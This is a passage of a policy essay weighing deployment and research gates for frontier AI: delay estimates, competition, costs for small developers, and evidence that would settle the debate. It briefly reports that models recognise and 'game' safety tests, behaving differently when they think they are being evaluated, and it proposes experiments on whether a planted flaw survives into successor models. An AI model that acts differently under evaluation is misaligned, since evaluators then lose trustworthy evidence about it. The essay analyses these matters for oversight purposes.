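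Recognising a test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and mistakenly believing that everything is a test can lead a model to cause harm. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think the situation is simulated. Good behaviour in such cases deserves less trust. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching their US counterparts within a few months.

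The best remaining evidence comes from real work, but a gate is supposed to come before that work. A developer can partly avoid this problem by starting with narrow permissions and a few staff whose use of the model is monitored. Gates that depend on a date, the security of the weights or a list of permissions are also less vulnerable, because a model can't pass them by behaving well during a short test.

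### What a delay costs and what it achieves

Gates can also slow work that makes AI safer. Researchers need strong models to study, and defenders used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious software flaws. Testers can cause delays too. After its July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most evaluation activity only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A developer that needed those results to pass a gate could have been delayed for weeks.

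The best reply is to apply the gate only to the dangerous use and leave other uses open, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does for safety research. The uses can overlap, since a better method for training agents might improve both their safety and their abilities, but the distinction still covers many cases. For defensive work, a developer can give vetted partners early access.

Another criticism is that short delays achieve too little. Lifland and the AI Futures Project have estimated the effects of Anthropic's measures with a model of how AI speeds up its own development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model for a separate calculation. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

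| Measure | Estimated delay | Main assumptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Other research continues | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before use in AI research | About 2 weeks until full automation of AI research; 4 weeks until automation of nearly all office work | The company keeps the rule as AI progress accelerates | Lifland |
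| 14-day wait | 37 days until superintelligence | Research continues with the best model already in use | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence | The same | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months until full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until automation of nearly all office work | Starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small | Lifland |

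Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges. He thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low, but even so, delaying pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only a small fraction of the six weeks. Pretraining is one of several sources of progress, and Anthropic's researchers can keep improving the models they already have. Waiting to use each new model in research has a larger effect, probably because the delay recurs with every model. The effect is still limited because researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

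These estimates give little support to Amodei's hope, quoted by Gould and Bostock, that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". But they measure only when certain abilities arrive. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous abilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it. Häggström, who compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, would say that the company should stop.

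### Definitions, competitors and small companies

Stages are hard to define, so a developer that dislikes a gate can dispute whether it has reached the stage where the gate applies. Exact triggers leave less room for dispute. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, for example, would depend mainly on the date training finished. The group also suggests measuring ability with a combined index of many tests, keeping some tests private, and letting third parties evaluate internal models. Enforcement would need people inside the company, since outsiders can't see when internal use starts. Amodei wants to require evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and Lifland agrees.

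**Competitors may not follow.** If only one company accepts a gate, it may lose customers and researchers to its competitors. Amodei replies that good practices spread. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in adopting them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic also draws its competitors into a faster race towards superintelligence.

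A common rule has some support. Parekh reports that in September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down, though Nvidia's chief executive had disagreed. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. However, a company shows much more commitment by accepting a delay it would rather avoid than by declaring its support publicly.

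Competition with China makes the objection harder to answer. Amodei thinks the United States has time to take reasonable precautions while it restricts China's access to chips, and Mowshowitz agrees. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. A gate that lasts days or weeks is compatible with both views, but a long pause during training is much harder to defend without an agreement.

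**Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small developers.** A hypothetical $2 million review would be 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and 20% for one that earns $10 million. California and New York deal with this by applying most duties only to large developers. The framework Anthropic (2026) proposed in June combines a test of dangerous capability with revenue and spending thresholds meant to capture very large developers. These thresholds protect small companies well, but a small company could one day build or steal a dangerous model, so a basic duty to secure such a model would have to apply regardless of the company's revenue.

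### Evidence that would decide between the positions

A gate at public release would deserve most of the effort if misuse by customers caused most of the serious harm, but less if most of it came from inside the developer. A record of incidents and near misses at every stage, in one format for all developers, would help to settle which is the main source. At present, developers disclose their own incidents unevenly, and an attack by a customer may never be traced to a particular model.

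Researchers could test the argument about successors on a small scale by giving a model a known flaw, having it produce data and code for a new model, and seeing whether the flaw survives the developer's normal checks. If the flaw rarely survived, the case for a gate before internal research would rest more on theft and direct harm.

Evaluators could write down what they expect from each early checkpoint and compare it with the model's later behavior under monitoring. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has started tracking the difference between tests and real use. If predictions from early checkpoints were almost as accurate as those made just before release, critics would lose their best argument against testing early. If both sets of predictions were poor, developers would have to rely more on security, narrow permissions and monitoring.

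Anthropic could help measure the benefits and drawbacks of its 14-day wait by publishing how much the wait slowed its research and which faults its staff found before it ended. A serious fault found on day ten would be a strong argument for waiting. Finding nothing would be ambiguous, since the models might be safe or the tests might be missing something. It will be easier to observe whether competitors follow. If OpenAI and Google adopt similar waits and let outsiders verify them, the fear that nobody will follow will look exaggerated.

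The case for narrowing the public–internal gap depends on what the public does with a new model. Researchers could compare what outsiders discovered in the months after Fable 5's release with what Anthropic's staff and its roughly 200 partner organisations already knew. Important new discoveries by outsiders would support early public release. If outsiders made few, a developer could more easily justify keeping a dangerous model with selected partners for longer, provided it also limited its own use.
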